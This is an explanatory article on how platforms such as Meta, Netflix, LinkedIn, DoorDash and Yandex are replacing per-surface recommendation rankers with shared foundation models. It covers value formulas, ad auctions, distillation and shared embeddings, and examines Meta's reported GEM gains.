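# Single foundation models that rank recommendations across many product surfaces

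## What is a recommendation surface, and why did each have its own model?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a stock too large to look through, such as posts on Instagram, films on Netflix or jobs on LinkedIn. A recommendation surface is a place in a product where the software makes such a choice, such as a home feed, a page of search results, an ad slot or a notification. A ranker is a model that scores the candidate items. For years the large platforms trained separate rankers, at least one per surface, each on that surface's own data. Since about 2023, Meta, Netflix, LinkedIn, Pinterest and others have been replacing many of them with large shared models that learn from behaviour on several surfaces. Engineers are doing this mostly to save work and make better predictions. But a model that learns from everything a user does in an app might also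 become better at holding that user's attention across the whole app, rather than just winning clicks on one surface.

One app can have many surfaces. Besides Feed, Stories and Reels, Instagram ranks the comments under a post, important notifications and the people a user might want to tag, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). A single screen can also hold several surfaces. Netflix's home page needs one ranking for its rows and another for the titles inside each row, according to Feng's talk *One model to rule recommendations* (2025). Spotify's *The Rise (and Lessons Learned) of ML Models to Personalize Content* (2021) lists three models for one home page: one for podcasts, one for shortcuts to familiar listening and one for playlists that might suit a new listener.

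### From billions of items to one screen

Explore is the part of Instagram for discovering new photos and videos. Meta's best model could not score billions of posts while the user waits, so the system narrows them down in stages, starting with models that need little compute and using more demanding ones on the posts that remain. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) explains the stages, and Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, an official page updated in June 2026, gives current numbers.

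The first stage, retrieval, fetches up to 1,500 posts. Some come from simple rules (such as what is trending), some resemble posts the user liked before, and some come from a "two-tower" network. This has one neural network for users and one for items, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves a user's embedding close to those of items the user engaged with, so the system can look up the nearest items. The lookup is very fast because the system can compute item embeddings in advance. But neither tower can use facts about a user and an item together, such as how often the user has liked the author's posts, and those facts are usually the strongest clues.

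An early ranking stage then cuts the 1,500 to 100. It uses another two-tower network, which Meta trained to predict whether the heavier model in the next stage would rank an item near the top. Training a small, fast model to reproduce the outputs of a large one is called distillation. The heavy model does use facts about the pair of user and post, and it predicts many separate actions for each of the 100 posts: that the user will like it, save it, comment on it, watch more than 95% of it, leave within three seconds, or press "Not Interested". The system combines these predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it. Finally, simple rules remove or demote harmful posts and keep one author from filling several places in a row.

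X, formerly Twitter, has a similar funnel. X says its For You feed mixes posts from followed accounts with posts found across the whole network, and that a single transformer model ranks them together. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the company's published code, the funnel narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, and the user gets 35 of them. The other 15 are spares, because a visibility check after the ranking may remove some posts.

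### The value formula

Turning many predictions into one score takes a weighted sum, which Meta calls a value model and which will be called the value formula here:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(hide) + …

Suppose the ranker predicts that a user will like a post with probability 0.05, comment on it with probability 0.01 and hide it with probability 0.002. With weights of 1, 10 and −20, the post scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.11. A second post, with probabilities of 0.08 for a like, 0.002 for a comment and 0.001 for a hide, scores 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.08 and ranks below the first. If the company lowers the comment weight from 10 to 5, the first post's score falls to 0.06 and the second's to 0.07, so they swap places even though the predictions haven't changed.

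The model learns the probabilities from records of what users did, and people set the weights. After Twitter first released code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the code did not include the weights. Twitter stored them separately because it changed them so often.

Meta's engineers often do not pick the weights by hand. They choose a goal metric and set limits for other metrics, and a search procedure (Bayesian optimization) tries out different weights on live users, sometimes for more than a month. People still choose the goal, but if they choose a metric that covers the whole app, a surface with its own ranker can serve that app-wide goal.

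X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, according to the Russian trade-press article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). In the blogger's reading, a like has weight 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, not counts of what other people did, so many readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to matter. A predicted report probability of 0.0001 subtracts about 0.023 from the score, roughly what a like probability of 0.05 adds. The formula also adds 0.004 for each second the viewer is likely to spend on the post, so ten seconds add 0.04, more than a 5% chance of a like does. In 2023 Narayanan had praised Twitter's formula for apparently leaving out such passive signals, since people look at many things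 they would never choose to share.

### What differs between a feed, a search page, an ad and a notification

Each surface has its own candidates and its own labels, which are the recorded outcomes a model is trained to predict. The final decision also differs between surfaces.

| Surface | Candidates | Typical labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home feed | Posts from followed accounts, plus suggestions | Like, comment, viewing time, hide | Put a list in order |
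| Search | Items that fit the words typed | Click or follow-up action, given the query | Match the query |
| Ad slot | Ads aimed at this kind of user | Click, purchase, sign-up | Run an auction |
| Notification | Events that might justify an interruption | Open, dismissal, opt-out | Send or stay silent |

The ad slot differs most from the other surfaces because a third party pays. Roughly, each advertiser bids an amount for an action, and the platform multiplies the bid by the predicted probability of that action. If an advertiser bids $20 per purchase and the predicted purchase probability is 0.001, showing the ad is worth 2 cents. A rival that bids $1 per click, with a predicted click probability of 0.03, wins because showing its ad is worth 3 cents. Platforms commonly adjust these figures for ad quality, and the price the winner pays often depends on the runner-up. The bid works like a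 weight in a feed, except that the advertiser sets it.

This makes it especially important that the ranker's predicted rates match the real ones. If the model predicts twice as many purchases as really happen, the first ad appears to be worth 4 cents and the wrong advertiser wins. Meta checks for such errors with calibration, the predicted rate of an action divided by the observed rate, which should be close to 1. Engineers can compensate for a steady error in a feed by changing a weight, but in an auction the error costs somebody money.

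A notification system can choose to send nothing. The best candidate therefore has to score above a threshold as well as above the other candidates, and someone has to set that threshold. A user can quickly scroll past a dull post in a feed, but a dull notification may lead them to turn notifications off, after which the company can no longer reach them that way.

### How a team knows that a ranker has improved

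Teams first test a new ranker offline, on recorded behaviour. A common measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If a user saw five posts and liked two, there are six pairs of one liked and one ignored post. A model that scores the liked post higher in five of those pairs has an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5. AUC depends only on order, so doubling every predicted probability would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUC. Meta prefers normalized entropy, which divides the model's average prediction error (its log loss) by the error of always guessing the average rate. Lower is better, and 1 means the model predicts no better than that guess.

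The next step is an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or the new system. Companies trust it more than offline tests because even large offline gains do not always carry over to real users. They commonly test each surface separately. The *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes three new models for one recommendation product, each tested against the existing system in a separate experiment on its own surface. These surfaces included landing pages, email and notifications. The ranking model raised conversions by 1.33% and daily active users by 0.10%.

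These small gains, and the small offline gains behind them, can still matter. AUC averages over all pairs, and most pairs are easy. A mature ranker already puts a friend's wedding above a post in a language the user cannot read. The remaining gains are largely in the close calls, which decide the top of the list. Small percentages also affect many people on a large service. With a billion daily users, 0.10% is a million people. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, treats a drop of 0.001 in normalized entropy as significant because it generally leads to a gain of about 0.5% on the company's main metrics. Instagram's engineers write that a 1% rise in time spent might justify doubling a system's computing costs, though a 0.05% rise probably would not.

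The 0.5% rule is rough, as the paper's launch shows. Normalized entropy fell by 0.0137 for the main engagement action and 0.0197 for the main consumption action, so the rule would predict gains of about 7% and 10%. The gains in the live test were 12.4% and 4.4%.

A gain in how much people consume also doesn't imply an equal gain in how often they visit. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports month-long tests of a successor to that model on a video platform with billions of users. A consumption metric, a category that includes watch time, rose by 4.11%. The two "topline" metrics, a category that includes visits and daily active users, rose by 0.217% and 0.037%. Perhaps visits have little room to grow among people who already open an app every day.

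### Why separate rankers, and what they cost

Because the surfaces made such different decisions, it was natural to give each its own model. The older rankers depended on features that engineers built by hand, such as a user's click rate on a topic over the past week, and the features useful for ranking jobs differ from those useful for ranking holiday videos. When Zhai and colleagues removed the hand-built features from Meta's older model, leaving only the raw signals that their new one used, its predictions became clearly worse. Separate models also let each team experiment without breaking another team's product, and fit its model to its own limits of time and computing power. Combining everything in one big model also offered less benefit than it does now, because the older designs stopped improving beyond a certain size.

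As a result, companies accumulated many models. Instagram had more than 1,000 by 2025, but far fewer surfaces, because the count includes separate models for each surface's funnel stages and running experiments. Shah and Yang (2026), two Netflix engineers, count more than 300 on their company's shared serving platform, which handles fraud detection as well as recommendations. Instagram's record-keeping didn't keep up with the growth. Teams kept their own lists of models in production, if they kept any, and an engineer on call at night might have to find a failing model's owner to learn whether the model was important. Estimating how much hardware a new model needed could take two days.

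Duplicated work was the larger waste. Feng describes Netflix teams processing the same viewing history in different ways. One model counted a user's actions, another counted them within several time windows, and a third compared past titles with the candidate. The teams also duplicated work on labels, and still built each new model largely from scratch. To use a good idea from one ranker in another, someone had to rebuild it there. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) reports more than 30 prediction tasks at LinkedIn, each with dedicated models that a team had developed over several years. LinkedIn could not simply reuse a feed model for jobs, because the model had learned from one kind of interaction with one kind of item.

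Separate training also limited what a ranker learned from a user's activity on other surfaces. A ranker could take in data from those surfaces, but an engineer had to think of each signal, build it and maintain it. Many of the signals that Meta lists for Explore concern Explore alone, such as the time a user has spent there on posts by a given author. Others include activity on other surfaces, such as a count of how often users watched at least three seconds of a reel anywhere on Instagram.

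The transformer removed much of that handwork. It is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it learns which earlier elements of a sequence bear on the next one. Zhai and colleagues fed it a user's history as a single sequence in order of time: an item, what the user did with it, the next item, and so on. They added slowly changing facts, such as the creators a user follows, to the same sequence, and dropped the hand-built counters because a large enough model can work out such counts from the raw events. A small network at the end used the result to predict several actions. Models of this kind kept improving as Meta added computing power, up to 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers a network learns), while the older design had levelled off at about 200 billion. Meta's variant may not be essential, since *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025)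 found that a standard transformer did about as well in its setting. The format matters for merging surfaces because a search, a click on an ad and a like in the feed can all appear in one sequence as events of the same kind. Zhai and colleagues expected this to help make possible foundation models (large models trained once and reused for many tasks) for recommendations, search and ads. Their live ranking test compared a new type of model with an old one, so the 12.4% is evidence for learning from action histories but not yet for merging surfaces.

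## In what ways can one model serve several surfaces?

Companies use the phrase "one model" for at least five arrangements. In the loosest, separate rankers use the same numerical summary of the user. In the tightest, a single network makes every prediction, and only the text of the question changes between surfaces. For example, a user might search for a tent in a shopping app, tap a result, and open the home feed a minute later. Whether the feed's ranker can use that search depends partly on the arrangement and partly on how often the platform updates its record of the user.

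### A shared user embedding

The platform trains one large network on users' histories, typically to predict what each user will engage with next. It then runs the network on each user's history and stores the resulting embedding, often a few hundred numbers, in a fast database. When the user opens the feed or searches, the ranker for that surface looks up the embedding and uses it alongside its other inputs, so the large network doesn't have to run then. The feed and search rankers use the same embedding but share no weights.

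*PALATE* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version at the delivery company DoorDash. It condenses the stores a customer has clicked on or ordered from into an embedding of 256 numbers, which a daily job refreshes. One ranker uses the embedding for ads on browsing pages, and another uses it for ads in search results. In offline tests, the embedding raised AUC by a relative 0.59% for browsing and 0.57% for search. Revenue also rose in live tests, but DoorDash launched the embedding together with other changes, so we can't tell from those tests how much it contributed.

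In this setup, the tap on a tent seller would reach the feed the next day, but the query would not, because DoorDash's histories don't yet include searches. Other systems refresh faster. *LFM4Ads*, a 2025 paper from Tencent, describes one that computes a new embedding each time it handles an ad for the user, while the ranker reads the last stored embedding.

A surface team can change its own ranker but not what the embedding contains. At DoorDash, for example, customers mostly reorder from a few favourites, and an embedding trained with equal weight on repeat and new businesses did not improve the browsing ranker. The 0.59% gain appeared when new businesses counted nine times as much as repeats in training. A new version of an embedding can also force every team that uses it to retrain, since each position in the list of numbers may now mean something different. According to *A Scalable and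 Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025), the changeover can therefore take months or even quarters.

### A large teacher for many small rankers

Distillation lets a platform benefit from a model that is too slow or expensive to run while the user waits. *Bridging the Gap* (Khani, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which covers Google's video recommendations, describes the usual three steps. Engineers train a large model, the teacher, on recorded outcomes. They use it to predict the outcomes in a smaller model's training data. Then they train the smaller model, the student, on both the real outcomes and the teacher's predictions.

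The teacher's predictions help because a single outcome carries little information. Suppose a user scrolled past a post about tents. The click label is 0, but the teacher, trained on many similar cases, predicts a click probability of 0.3. Suppose the student predicts 0.1. With log loss, the push on the student's raw score is the difference between its prediction and the target, so the label pushes the score down by 0.1 and the teacher's prediction pushes it up by 0.2. If both count equally, the student's prediction rises, and training on this example alone would settle it at 0.15.

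A teacher also passes on its errors, so Google and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, give the student separate prediction heads, which are small output layers that each predict one action. One head learns from the teacher, while the head that serves users learns only from real outcomes. Training both heads improves the layers they share. In a ByteDance test (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Rec-Distill*), the best version with two heads raised AUC by 0.44%, compared with 0.36% with one.

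When the user opens the feed, only the feed's student runs. It shares no weights with the search ranker, even if both learned from the same teacher. The student can use the tent search at 8:01 only if its inputs include recent searches. If they do, what it learned from the teacher may help it use those searches better.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LoopFM* that a single number predicted by the teacher cannot make up for inputs that the student lacks. Meta therefore combines distillation with a shared embedding by storing the teacher's embeddings of a user's past interactions and feeding them to the small student rankers. This roughly doubled the share of the teacher's improvement that reached the students.

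Even a good student keeps only part of a larger teacher's gain. Ding and colleagues found that students kept between 45% and 64% of the teacher's AUC gain in three applications. Khani and colleagues' AUC figures imply that the student kept about a third of the gain from a teacher twice its size and a quarter from one four times its size. The larger teacher still raised live engagement more, by 0.85% against 0.42% for the smaller one.

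Surface teams can add inputs, redesign the student model and choose which of the teacher model's predictions it copies, but developing a new teacher can take months. At Google, copying only the predictions of engagement and satisfaction raised engagement by 1.13%, while copying every prediction raised it by 0.85%.

A teacher model can have many students without having learned from many surfaces. Khani and colleagues (2024) listed learning from many surfaces as future work. Meta (2025) describes GEM, an ads model that learns across surfaces and teaches hundreds of smaller models. Some very large models do not need a student. Meta (2026) reports that an ads model on the scale of a large language model has been running live on Instagram since late 2025.

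### Stale teachers and stale embeddings

Engineers can train a teacher to recognize cats just once because cats' appearance doesn't change, but in recommendation, new users and items arrive every day and tastes change. Ding and colleagues write that a teacher's performance falls quickly once it stops learning from new data. Even a constantly trained teacher lags somewhat, since it has to learn from recent behaviour and store its predictions before a student can train on them.

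ByteDance shortens the delay by saving the teacher's predictions as the teacher processes each new batch of training data, so students can use them within minutes. Meta calls the problem "stale supervision" and corrects the teacher's predictions with a small adapter trained on the latest outcomes. *External Large Foundation Model* (2025) had proposed the adapter for this kind of mismatch between teacher and student data.

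A stale embedding leaves out the user's latest actions, whereas a stale teacher teaches the student outdated patterns in what such actions predict. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) measured how much old embeddings and old models hurt results at the Russian search company Yandex. Its ad system stores an embedding of up to 8,192 past events, including searches and ordinary clicks, and a smaller live network processes the latest 100.

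Ovchinnikov and colleagues measured how much the system reduced the existing ad ranker's prediction error. Using an embedding five days out of date reduced that gain by 0.38 points, and using a model six months out of date reduced it by 3.40. They conclude that retraining the model regularly matters much more than refreshing embeddings frequently. However, they compare a five-day delay with a six-month one. Per day of delay, the old embedding caused about four times as large a reduction as the old model.

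Yandex refreshes the stored embedding when a user clicks an ad, and otherwise once a week. The tent search might therefore take days to appear in the embedding, but the live network could use the search at 8:01. On desktop search ads, the live network alone gained 5.75 points, and adding the stored embedding brought the total to 11.7, so recent events and long history each contributed about half of the gain.

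### A shared backbone, tuned for each surface

Yandex trains both networks from the same starting point and then adapts them to a particular ad surface. More generally, a platform first trains a backbone, the main body of a network, on histories from many surfaces. Each surface team then puts a copy in its own ranker and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the team's own data and labels. The copies start with the same weights but diverge, except in any layers that the teams freeze. "One model" here refers to a common origin, since the feed and search end up running different networks.

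When the user opens the feed, the feed's copy processes the user's history up to that moment. If the app adds searches to this history immediately, the tent search can influence the feed at 8:01. The history can also record the surface where each event happened. *PinFM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Pinterest, attaches a surface type to every event so the backbone can treat a tap in search differently from a tap in the feed.

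A surface team can, on its own, change its inputs, labels, prediction heads and copy of the backbone, but not the backbone's original training. It has to fine-tune again to benefit from a new backbone. ZenML's *Integrating Foundation Models into Production Personalization Systems* (2025), a summary of Netflix's approach, points out that separate fine-tuned versions give the company more models to maintain.

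Fine-tuning a shared model for one surface can be worth the trouble. In Yandex's tests on search ads, a model trained jointly for three ad surfaces gained 7.5 points, and extra training on search ads alone raised the gain to 8.5. Adding users' clicks on ordinary search results to the histories helped more than this fine-tuning did, raising the gain to 11.0.

### One live ranker with a surface label

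The platform can also keep one set of weights for all surfaces. It mixes their training examples and labels each one by surface, such as "feed" or "search". All the examples train a shared backbone, while separate heads predict particular actions, such as a like in the feed or a purchase after a search. *OneModel* (2026) reports one shared model for recommendations, ads and merchant ranking.

A shared ranker receives the user's history, the candidate items and a label for the surface, such as "feed". It needs the label because the same history can call for different items on different surfaces. Someone who searches for a tent probably wants to see tents on the search page, but might prefer a camping video in the feed. The search reaches the feed's ranker no sooner than it would if each surface had its own fine-tuned copy, but training on search examples directly changes the weights that the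 feed uses.

This leaves the feed team less independent. It can still adjust its candidates and value formula, and it can retrain its own heads if the backbone stays fixed. A change to the backbone affects every surface, so an improvement for the feed could make search worse, and the company has to test both.

Several heads alone do not make a model of this kind: Instagram's Explore ranker also predicts many actions, but all for one surface.

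### One language model with a prompt for each task

The most unified design replaces the surface label and separate heads with text. The platform further trains a language model on user behaviour written out in words. When the user opens the feed, software writes a prompt with a description of the user, some recent activity and a candidate post, and the question of whether the user will like the post. The probability of the answer "yes" can serve as the score. A search page or notification uses the same weights with a different question. LinkedIn's 360Brew, a pre-production model with 150 billion parameters, handled its tasks without separate fine-tuning for each, according to Sanjabi and Firooz.

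The tent search can affect the ranking as soon as the software includes it in the prompt. A surface team can change the wording of its prompt, or the part of the history it includes, without training anything, whereas changing the weights would affect every other surface. The main drawback is the extra computation, because a history written as text is much longer than a list of item numbers. Chen and colleagues chose item numbers for this reason.

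*Query as Anchor* (2026) describes a method at the payment company Alipay that requires less computation. The model processes a user's history once, then reuses the result with a short query for each task. But Alipay updates these histories daily, so a search for a tent might not affect recommendations until the next day. Sharing a model closely therefore does not guarantee fresh information, and a completely separate feed ranker could use the search within seconds if an engineer had connected it to the user's latest searches.

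### The same design on three surfaces

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UNIQUE*, describe a system that serves the home feed, discovery page and short-video section of Baidu's main mobile app. They call it "unified" because one network both retrieves and ranks items. UNIQUE assigns each item one of 16,384 codes, and similar items often share a code. It picks the 100 codes that best suit the user and passes 30 items from each to the later stages of the system.

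All three surfaces use the same architecture, but each has its own input features and training data. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the surfaces share any trained weights. They contrast the design with maintaining separate retrieval models, which might suggest a single network, but their description also fits three models with the same architecture, each trained separately. In that case, what the video model learns would not improve the feed.

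The live test does not show whether shared training works better than separate training, because Baidu compared UNIQUE with its older retrieval system. Total watch time rose by 0.96% over a week, but UNIQUE supplied only 22.5% of the retrieved candidates.

### What "one model" can mean

When a company announces "one model", two useful questions are which weights the surfaces share while the app is running and how recent a history those weights process.

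| Arrangement | Weights in common while the app runs | What runs when the feed opens | When the tent search can count | What a surface team can change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared user embedding | None in the rankers, which read the output of one network | The feed's ranker, after a lookup | After the next refresh, often a day later, if the history includes searches | Its whole ranker, but not the embedding |
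| Shared teacher | None | The feed's student | At once, if the student reads recent searches | Its inputs, its design and which predictions to copy |
| Shared backbone, fine-tuned | Only layers that the teams froze | The feed's own copy, inside its ranker | At once, if the live history includes searches | Its ranker and its copy, but not the original training |
| One live ranker | The backbone | The common ranker, with the label "feed" | At once, if the live history includes searches | Its candidates, value formula and, with a fixed backbone, its heads |
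| One language model | All | The common model, with a feed prompt | As soon as the prompt includes it | Its prompt, candidates and value formula |

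## What has Meta merged, and what does it still run separately?

Meta has gone furthest in merging its ads models. By October 2026, one large model was learning to predict clicks and conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or an app install) for ads on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other ad surfaces. But that model is mainly used to train smaller ones, and hundreds of these still select the ads people see. For organic content, the posts and videos that nobody pays Meta to show, the company has announced a plan to merge its systems and reported a first research result, but it hasn't announced a launch.

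### From one video model to one system for everything

In March 2024 Tom Alison, the executive in charge of Facebook, told investors that Meta wanted one model to recommend all of Facebook's video, and later the posts in its feed too. Meta had just tried a new kind of model on Reels, its short videos, and watch time had risen by 8% to 10%. The new model had served only Reels, so the rise is not evidence for merging models across products.

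Meta had already begun merging its ads models. Lattice, which it introduced in 2023, is a design for large ads models that each replace several specialized ones. By late 2025, Lattice had replaced about 100 models and raised conversions by nearly 3%, according to *Meta Platforms Q3 2025* (2025), a summary of the company's results on the investment site The Acquirer's Multiple. It is unclear from the summary which ads the 3% covers or what Meta compared them with. Many models remained separate, since Meta still referred to hundreds of user-facing ads models in November 2025.

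A few weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had described the company to investors as "three giant transformers", which run Facebook, Instagram and ads recommendations. He said Meta was working on combining them into a "single unified AI system" (Meta, 2025). This description simplifies a lot, since Instagram alone had more than 1,000 models that year. Its "giant transformer" is presumably either its most important model or a design that many of its models use. He did not explain what the three would share once combined, so a "single unified AI system" could mean a common teacher, a common backbone or a single live ranker.

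In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that Meta was building foundation models to power organic and ads recommendations simultaneously. By July 2026, Meta had continued training a large model on recommendation data and had seen "healthy scaling laws", meaning that the model improved predictably as Meta made it bigger or trained it for longer. Li called this a first research milestone. The result suggests that the approach deserves more computing power, but not yet that a joint model would rank posts or ads better than the present systems do.

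### How GEM uses a long history

Meta built its central recommendation model for ads, which brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's ad revenue gains 26% on the day a New Mexico judge*). It launched the model, called the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), in 2025. Meta wrote in August 2026 that GEM has trillions of sparse parameters and billions of dense ones. The sparse parameters are mostly large tables of embeddings for users and items, and a single prediction looks up only a tiny part of them. The dense parameters do the calculations that turn those embeddings into a prediction.

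GEM predicts only what people will do with ads, but it already learns from what they do with organic posts too. Its input includes each user's history in chronological order, with clicks and views on both ads and organic posts. It also uses unordered facts, such as the user's age and location or the ad's format.

A simple system can lose useful information when it combines a user's history with the other facts, because it condenses the history into a short embedding before considering the ad. If a user looked at tents, running shoes and baby clothes last month and the candidate ad is for a sleeping bag, the embedding may have lost the useful details about the tents. The 2025 version of GEM used a design called InterFormer to avoid this. Some of its layers process the full history, and the layers between them combine a summary of it with the other facts. The next history layer can then use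 the result.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Kunlun*, describe the successor that Meta adopted for the 2026 version. It keeps the alternation but uses computing power much more efficiently. The main steps are these:

1. The facts without an order generate weights, and the model uses these to transform every event in the history. The same click on a tent can therefore have one representation when the ad is for a sleeping bag and another when it is for shoes.
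2. Each event then draws on the events around it. Kunlun encodes how much time passed between events as well as their order, because a click from yesterday and one from last month can sit side by side in a sparse history.
3. A pooling step condenses the history into a fixed number of embeddings. In one example configuration, clicks get 32 of these, while ads that the user merely saw get 16.
4. The model combines these summaries with the other facts and passes the result to the next layer.

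Much of the saving comes from leaving out comparisons that matter little. Comparing every event in a history of 1,000 with every other would take a million comparisons per layer. Kunlun compares each event only with its neighbours, for example the 100 before and the 100 after it, which takes fewer than 200,000. GEM's engineers later divided the history into blocks of 64 events and compared events only within each block, which takes about 63,000 comparisons for the same history. Kunlun also skips the second step in every other layer and the first and third steps in the remaining ones. Without these skips, the model would need 43% more computation for the same accuracy.

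Hou and colleagues found that error then falls steadily with the amount of computation:

NE(C) = NE₀ − η × log(C / C₀)

Here NE is normalized entropy, the measure of error, C is the amount of computation, and NE₀ is the error at a starting amount C₀. Each doubling of C lowers the error by the same amount, set by η. Kunlun's reported η is about twice InterFormer's. At 6 billion operations per prediction, both designs beat an older one, Wukong, by 0.31%. At 180 billion, Kunlun beat Wukong by 0.79%, and InterFormer beat it by 0.50%.

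The three designs were trained on identical data at each size, so the comparison isolates the effect of a better design and can't show whether data from many surfaces helped. Meta has put Kunlun into its major ads models, where it improved "topline metrics" by 1.2%. Hou and colleagues do not name the metrics.

Like Yandex's ad system, GEM divides the work between an offline network, which stores an embedding of a long history, and a lighter live one. Meta designed the offline network to work for any ads ranking task with little adaptation. Meta also found that histories with a mix of views, clicks and purchases gave better predictions than histories with only one type of action. This is a reason to pool different kinds of behaviour, although a mix of actions is not the same as a mix of surfaces.

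### How GEM teaches the models that choose ads

In the 2025 system, some major ads models, which used the same kinds of data as GEM, learned from it directly. For the rest, intermediate foundation models, each specialized in one domain, learned from GEM first, and the small rankers then learned from them.

The small rankers learned from the large models through methods such as distillation and shared embeddings, and some also reused components of the large models, including their weights. GEM combines three of the arrangements that companies call "one model". Two ad surfaces may share a teacher model, a stored embedding and a few layers but still run different rankers.

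As at Google, student models kept a smaller share of the teacher model's improvement as the teacher grew, according to Zheng and colleagues. Meta's remedy, LoopFM, gives the student a record of the teacher's inner workings as an extra input.

GEM already has to process an ad that a user saw to make a prediction for distillation, and LoopFM saves the numbers in several of GEM's inner layers during the same run. There can be up to a million numbers, so a small network compresses them into a much shorter list. The system then rounds each number in the list to one of 16 values (0.40 becomes 0.375, for example), which takes a quarter of the storage of 16-bit numbers. It puts a user's saved lists in order of time, perhaps the latest 200 from the past 30 days, and the small ranker uses this sequence to score new ads.

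Zheng and colleagues show mathematically that what the student gains has three parts:

gain = information in the user's past behaviour + information from inputs that only the teacher has − information lost in compression

The second term matters most for merging. GEM learns from many domains, while each small ranker handles a single domain or stage of the funnel, and LoopFM passes some of GEM's broader knowledge to these rankers. Because of the third term, a student can get worse even when its teacher improves, if the new teacher's embeddings lose more in compression than the old ones did.

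LoopFM raised conversions by 0.5% in the first half-year after its launch, and two more launches in the next half-year added 1.03% and 1.22%. If the three gains compound and cover the same ads, they total about 2.8%. These results combine the effects of the three terms, so the share from other surfaces is unknown.

Another method, Solaris, which Meta calls "elastic pre-computation", does some of the large model's work before an ad slot needs filling. Instagram's very large live ads model is an exception to Meta's reliance on small rankers.

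### The move to one central model

In October 2026 Meta announced that GEM had changed from "isolated per-domain optimizations" to a single central model. Before that, the company said, each surface and each advertising goal had its own prediction system. GEM now jointly predicts clicks on all ad surfaces and conversions for the major goals, such as app installs and purchases on an advertiser's website.

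Suppose a user taps an ad for a tent on Instagram and buys the tent on the seller's website. Previously, the tap would train a model of Instagram clicks, and the purchase would train a model of website conversions. Now both train the same central weights, which GEM also uses to predict what people will do with ads on Facebook. This could help most with conversions, which are rare compared with ad views, so a model for one surface and one goal may have few examples to learn from.

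The change may be smaller than the announcement makes it sound. In November 2025, Meta wrote that GEM could use engagement with video ads on Instagram to improve predictions for ads in the Facebook feed, so the surfaces were evidently not isolated then. The main difference may be that GEM now does the work of the specialized foundation models that used to sit between it and the small rankers, but Meta hasn't confirmed whether those models are gone.

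Meta still runs the small rankers, along with separate systems for other stages of the ads funnel. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists three systems from a company announcement of 28 October 2026: GEM, Andromeda and GenRecs. Andromeda handles the first step of finding ads that might suit the user. GenRecs predicts the most relevant ads for a person, including new ads with little history. It is probably the "Generative Recommender" that Li introduced in July. Li said that this system uses language models to predict the best ad for a user, rather than scoring every possible ad individually, and that Meta had deployed a first version in retrieval.

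### What the reported gains measure

Meta has published several rounds of gains for GEM.

| Announced | Reported gain | What Meta credits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, for the second quarter | Conversions up 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed | The launch of GEM |
| January 2026 | Ad clicks up 3.5% on Facebook, conversions up more than 1% on Instagram | More computing power and a new model of user histories |
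| July 2026, for the second quarter | Ad clicks up 8.3% and conversions up 15.7% on Facebook | GEM, together with new models of users' interests |
| October 2026 | Conversions up 18.9% and click-through rate up 12% across ad surfaces and goals | GEM |
| October 2026, for the past year | Conversions up 5.8% on Facebook, 4.1% on Instagram and 1.6% off-site, for "targeted users" | GEM, "additionally" |

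Meta reports some of these gains in more than one announcement. For example, its post on the offline network gives a "cumulative" rise in conversions of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, with 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook. These figures are the sums of the first two rows of the table. The announcement of 28 October 2026 repeats the 8.3% and 15.7% from July.

The 2025 figures have an implied baseline, the ads system before GEM, but the 18.9% figure has none. *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Meta does not state what it compared GEM with, over what period, or whether the figure comes from live tests. Meta also does not explain how it averaged across surfaces or what "targeted users" means.

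The meaning of the 18.9% depends on its baseline. If it covers all gains since GEM's launch, it includes those from 2025. If it compares the 2026 version with the previous one, GEM improved far more in its second year than in its first. A simple average over dozens of surfaces could also be high because of large gains on a few small ones.

The July figures are a little more informative because they cover one app and one quarter. People clicked on more ads, and if both figures cover the same ads, conversions (purchases or other desired actions) per click also rose by about 7%, since 1.157 divided by 1.083 is about 1.07. One would expect this from better matching rather than from ads that merely attract more clicks.

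Even a clear baseline would not separate the effect of merging from the effect of scale. GEM's training used four times as much computing power in August 2026 as a year earlier, and the new version is 2.5 times as complex as earlier ones. Over roughly the same period, Meta introduced Kunlun and LoopFM, which bring their own gains. Any of these changes could have raised conversions even if each surface had kept its own large model.

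To find out how much merging contributed, Meta would have to train one central model and a set of per-surface models with the same design, histories and total computing power, then use each to train the live rankers in an A/B test. Its announcements about GEM don't include this comparison. Based on the published numbers, I think scale and design explain a good part of the gain, since Hou and colleagues measured an effect of design directly. Merging could have contributed a little or a lot.

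None of the figures in the table measures time spent in Meta's apps either. An ads model that predicts purchases better earns Meta more from the time users already spend in its apps, but it doesn't necessarily lead them to spend more time there.

### Posts, videos and notifications

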